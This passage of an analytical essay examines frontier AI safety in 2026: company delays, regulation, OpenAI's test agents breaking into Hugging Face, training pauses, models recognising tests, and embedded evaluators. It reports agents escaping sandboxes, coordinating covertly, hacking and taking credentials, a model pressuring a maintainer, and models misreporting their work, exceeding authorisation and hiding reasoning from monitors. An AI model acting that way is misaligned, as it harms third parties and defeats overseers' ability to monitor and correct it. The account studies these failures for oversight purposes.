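Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches gives two reasons to doubt that this proves the market rewards caution. A widely followed stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy. In its October filing, the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the announcement wasn't entirely news. Meanwhile, the products customers were paying for had come out on schedule.

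Tech Trenches also asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay happened, since only the company knew when it had planned to start. The embedded evaluators might be able to check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, complained more broadly to Fortune (2026) about temporary slowdowns in September. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and said companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

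### Are the warnings marketing?

Some people think the warnings serve the companies' interests, because telling customers that a product could destroy the world also suggests that it is powerful. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that AI companies were using safety to keep competitors out of their market and would "make a lot of money". Strict rules also tend to be easier for large companies to follow than for small ones. Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to its own advantage, as early as October 2025.

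Zvi's reading of the share filing suggests that Anthropic softened its account of the danger for investors. If the companies' warnings were insincere, we would expect them to be loudest where the companies were selling something. Some employees also had a lot to lose. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would destroy the value of his shares for a 1 percent better chance of surviving, though writing this is easier than doing it. After years of listening to corporate claims, Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders weren't faking their concern.

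The companies may well be sincere in their warnings and also benefit from them. The self-interest argument is weak either way. If the warnings are marketing, the companies profit from talking about danger without having to reduce it. If they are honest, people who believe their work could kill everyone have carried on with a six-week delay. Anthropic's leaders would answer that they have often given up revenue and part of their lead for safety, and Zvi, a frequent critic, agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they sometimes have. The pattern fits the judgment-proof firm, which takes cheap precautions but hesitates over expensive ones.

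### Rules that change the incentives

By the end of 2026, governments had begun to change these calculations slightly. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

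The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. The law's duty to report incidents probably matters more than the fine, since it makes incidents easier to trace. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a substantially higher catastrophic risk. The duty might therefore not cover an agent that hacked a website and hurt nobody. Hanson's plan to charge companies for near misses had a similar gap.

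In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework that would keep California's general approach to catastrophic risk but count any theft of a model's weights as a critical incident. SB 53 counts a theft only if somebody dies or is injured.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if the breach injures no one. The fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $1 billion for Anthropic. A manager deciding whether to report an embarrassing escape would have reason to take that seriously.

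The American federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed one set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

An outside auditor can find problems that employees have got used to, and can make it harder for a company to hide them. But companies that hire their own auditors can choose agreeable ones, as banks did with the rating agencies before 2008. How well audits work depends largely on what the auditors must check and whom they must tell. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

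## Frontier AI: who notices danger, and who can stop it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents copied some private code and data, though Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with anything its users download. OpenAI later published a long account of what its staff had seen beforehand, which makes the incident the best test so far of whether engineers at a frontier AI company notice danger and stop it.

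### Three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times between late May and early July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued | The leaders who handled the trouble in July didn't know what the team had seen |
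| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents that were using the message board and moving around OpenAI's network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop | They misjudged the danger |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service and put it out of action | Staff took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing on 7 July | They repaired the damage, but their leaders didn't grasp that the agents were working together |

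The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself, using AI to sort its security alerts. When the company announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

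OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. The agents had attacked OpenAI's systems again, which set off an alert on 19 July. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The discovery might have taken longer if the agents had not attacked OpenAI again, although Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

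People noticed the danger every time, and on 5 July they used their authority to halt the tests. Vigilance failed between those two steps, because staff misread the signs in June and the leaders in charge in July hadn't heard what others knew. As with the 737 MAX, different people had different parts of the evidence, and the decision-makers hadn't put them together.

The June decision may have looked reasonable at the time, because the test measured hacking ability and unauthorized hacking can look like a good result. But the agents' written reasoning was easier to interpret. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part. OpenAI had software for monitoring such reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate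 is generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, also investigated, reading about 1,300 records of the agents' work. But OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. All three warnings came earlier. The only public account of what OpenAI's staff knew therefore comes from OpenAI, whose technical report gives the date of the decision to continue but no reason for it. More may come out, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and other states have asked it to preserve its documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

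### When OpenAI did stop

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and would slow the model's development (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 18 August the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety.

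The company also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run. If a set of agents needs 10,000 chips, monitoring them takes about 2,000 more. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use those chips to build a better model.

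OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alerts. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the work. On 27 June, the test had continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is what Yandell Henderson wanted for leaded gasoline in 1925.

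OpenAI still found it hard to stop quickly. On 20 September an agent in training reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no access to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether to stop it. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert.

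The agent had only asked the chatbot for the capital of France and then sent 18 more questions, most of them about its task. OpenAI nevertheless abandoned that model's training and paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It restarted training on 1 October without internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. By November its systems could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and stopped a job automatically if monitors detected that the model had reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. The automatic stop matters more than the 35-second halt, because most of the delay in September came from people deciding what to do.

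During the pause, OpenAI also confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. It was also better at finishing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so OpenAI gave up something customers wanted.

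Vigilance worked at every step in this case. Staff tested the model, understood the results and reported them to people who then cancelled the launch. In 2025, OpenAI had gone ahead with GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Self-interest probably helped this time, since customers don't like agents that lie about their work.

### Would it have happened without July?

OpenAI would probably have slowed Astra's development anyway. Since April 2025, its policy on dangerous abilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, had required extra safeguards during the development of any model at the critical level. The company later concluded that Astra, which took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, had reached that level. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But it named the incident as one of two developments behind the August slowdown,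 and the extra monitoring closed a gap that the incident had exposed.

In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and testing continued. In September, a single agent did so for a trivial purpose, and the company paused its most advanced work until 1 October. The July attack on Hugging Face is the most obvious explanation for the change in response, though Astra's abilities and growing public alarm must also have contributed.

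OpenAI tested its models for alignment before July, but afterwards it demanded stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", so the model might have passed if the bar had been slightly lower.

An optimist can fairly say that OpenAI learned in weeks what took the lead industry decades. But OpenAI's engineers became much more vigilant only after their agents had attacked another company, and the vigilance argument depends on engineers acting before serious harm.

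### Tests that models can recognise

Pinker expected developers to test an AI system before trusting it with anything important. Frontier companies do test their models, often at great length, but the results are harder to interpret because newer models more often show signs of recognising that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI found more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in earlier models, according to the model's system card, which describes its safety tests.

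Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the tasks it classifies as real and 1 percent of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 1.8 percent of them (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5). If the next model recognises 95 percent of tests but is otherwise identical, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1.2 percent. They could honestly report that the problem had shrunk by a third, although the model would still misbehave in 5 percent of real tasks.

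As with Volkswagen's cars, repeating the same test wouldn't reveal the mistake. Nobody knows how large the effect is in real models, and a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would have otherwise. But Pinker's premise requires both careful engineers and tests that show how a model will behave when it isn't being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran into this problem while investigating an accident of its own. In July 2026 it was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

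In its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute says that when it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. It attacked despite seeming to have the understanding that Pinker counted on in 2019.

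Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay. They also stated more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

According to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol also took two unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests. The institute thinks one possible reason is that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet. It's discouraging that a body whose job is to catch such dangers made this mistake.

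A model can also mistake reality for a test. When Anthropic's Mythos attacked another company's systems, its written reasoning included "I'm fairly confident that it's a simulated internet". Hindustan Times reports that an outside contractor had told Anthropic's models they were in a simulation but had left them connected to the real internet.

Tests can even make a product look more dangerous than it is. In July, OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards to measure what its models could do. It later found that the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. The lower risk in the public product wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, which was attacked during the test.

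Engineers can make up for an unreliable test by monitoring the model continuously. OpenAI's new monitors do this partly by reading the model's written reasoning, which helps only if that reasoning is an accurate record of its thinking. Astra has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning than earlier models had, and in some safety tests it leaves out much of its thinking. Tomek Korbak, who works on safety at OpenAI, says he is "deeply worried" that this kind of monitoring is getting harder. If he's right, the extra 20 percent of computing power will provide less safety with each new model.

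### What employees can do

Employees of AI companies have been much more outspoken than Boeing's engineers were. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on safety at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, whose job is to make Anthropic's models safe, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten.

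Amodei published his proposal to pace AI development soon afterwards, and Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Amodei had worried about these dangers for years, so the timing doesn't prove that Coxon and Hubinger changed his mind. But their bosses at least responded in public, a better reception than Richard Bowen got at Citigroup.

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought they could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might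 slow down or hold back. Less than a week later, it announced its six-week training delay.

It's hard to know how much weight to give that report, because "many" could mean dozens of people or thousands, and worried employees are probably more likely than others to talk to journalists. Loud complaints aren't necessarily a bad sign, since staff who feel safe speaking up report more problems, as in the hospitals Edmondson studied.

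Employees also have some power because they can leave. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it hadn't paused in August. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. But resignations make the company less vigilant, because the employees most likely to resign over a danger are often those most likely to spot the next one.

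Executives still hold most of the power to stop dangerous work. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under the new 30-minute rule, staff can pause a dangerous run, which is more authority than Morton Thiokol's engineers had the night before the *Challenger* launch. But the rule covers only an alert on a particular run, so staff can't use it to act on a general belief that the company is moving too fast.

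### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators may catch what a company's own staff miss. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR roughly the access its employees have, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi praises the choice of groups but complains that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman had promised evaluators.

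Apollo's agreement shows what the access involves. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI checking four claims:

- Training didn't encourage models to work secretly against the company.
- Demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it while working inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information supports Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell its evaluators only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This restriction could matter a great deal because the computer records of 27 June show what the agents did, but only the people on call can explain why they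 let the test continue.

METR has shown that an evaluator can publicly disagree with the company it examines. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating this acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on anything it had observed.

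That looks like a success for outside evaluation, even if nobody can show that METR's work caused the announcement. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. This may be a good reason, but other experts can't check METR's conclusion without the evidence.

Evaluators can also publish a warning, but they can't order a company to act on it. METR, for example, has to persuade Anthropic's managers or embarrass them. Bank examiners have more power because they work for a regulator that can restrict what a bank does.

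### Are the accidents useful warnings?

Humanity has survived every AI accident so far and been able to learn from it. The kind of harm determines whether that will continue and how useful testing is.

| Kind of harm | Survivability | Test fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Faults customers see at once | Very good, because companies can quickly replace a bad model | Fair, though tests missed GPT-4o's flattery |
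| Slow or diffuse social harms | Society can learn, but perhaps only after years of harm | Poor, because short tests can't show what years of use will do |
| Misuse by others | Good for fraud and most hacking; much less certain for a biological attack | Fair for what a model can do; poor for what criminals will do with it |
| Loss of control | Good so far; perhaps none with a much stronger system | Poor, and probably getting worse as models recognise more tests |

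OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". LeCun's theory of gradual progress implies that such incidents are useful. The agents were capable enough to frighten people but not to do lasting damage, and they left records that investigators could study. By late September OpenAI had better monitoring and a rule for stopping dangerous work, and it was willing to pause over an agent's questions to a chatbot. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign.

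Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, complains in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the industry meets its problems with "afterthought, rather than forethought", and he expects more such incidents. The repairs after July didn't prevent the escape in September because they had left a gap open. OpenAI had also kept a few connections through which its models might reach the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI set AI agents to attack these connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one.

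Stronger models may also fail in ways that weaker ones don't. OpenAI wants to write a "safety case" for each major training run, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that it's difficult to make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. A new model might also recognise that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with aircraft.

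Learning from accidents could even make later ones harder to see, if training against the behavior that monitors caught teaches models to hide it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said the company knows about this risk and designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

The lessons about organisation seem the most likely to carry over. However capable the model is, somebody has to watch the tests, tell the people in charge what they find and have the authority to stop them. The near-miss experiments suggest that companies may forget this if enough escapes end harmlessly. OpenAI's lessons about its models' behaviour are less certain to last, because they come from agents that left messages where staff could find them and crashed an internal service a week before breaking into Hugging Face. A more careful system might have given staff none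 of the three warnings they had in 2026, which were still not enough for them to recognise the danger.
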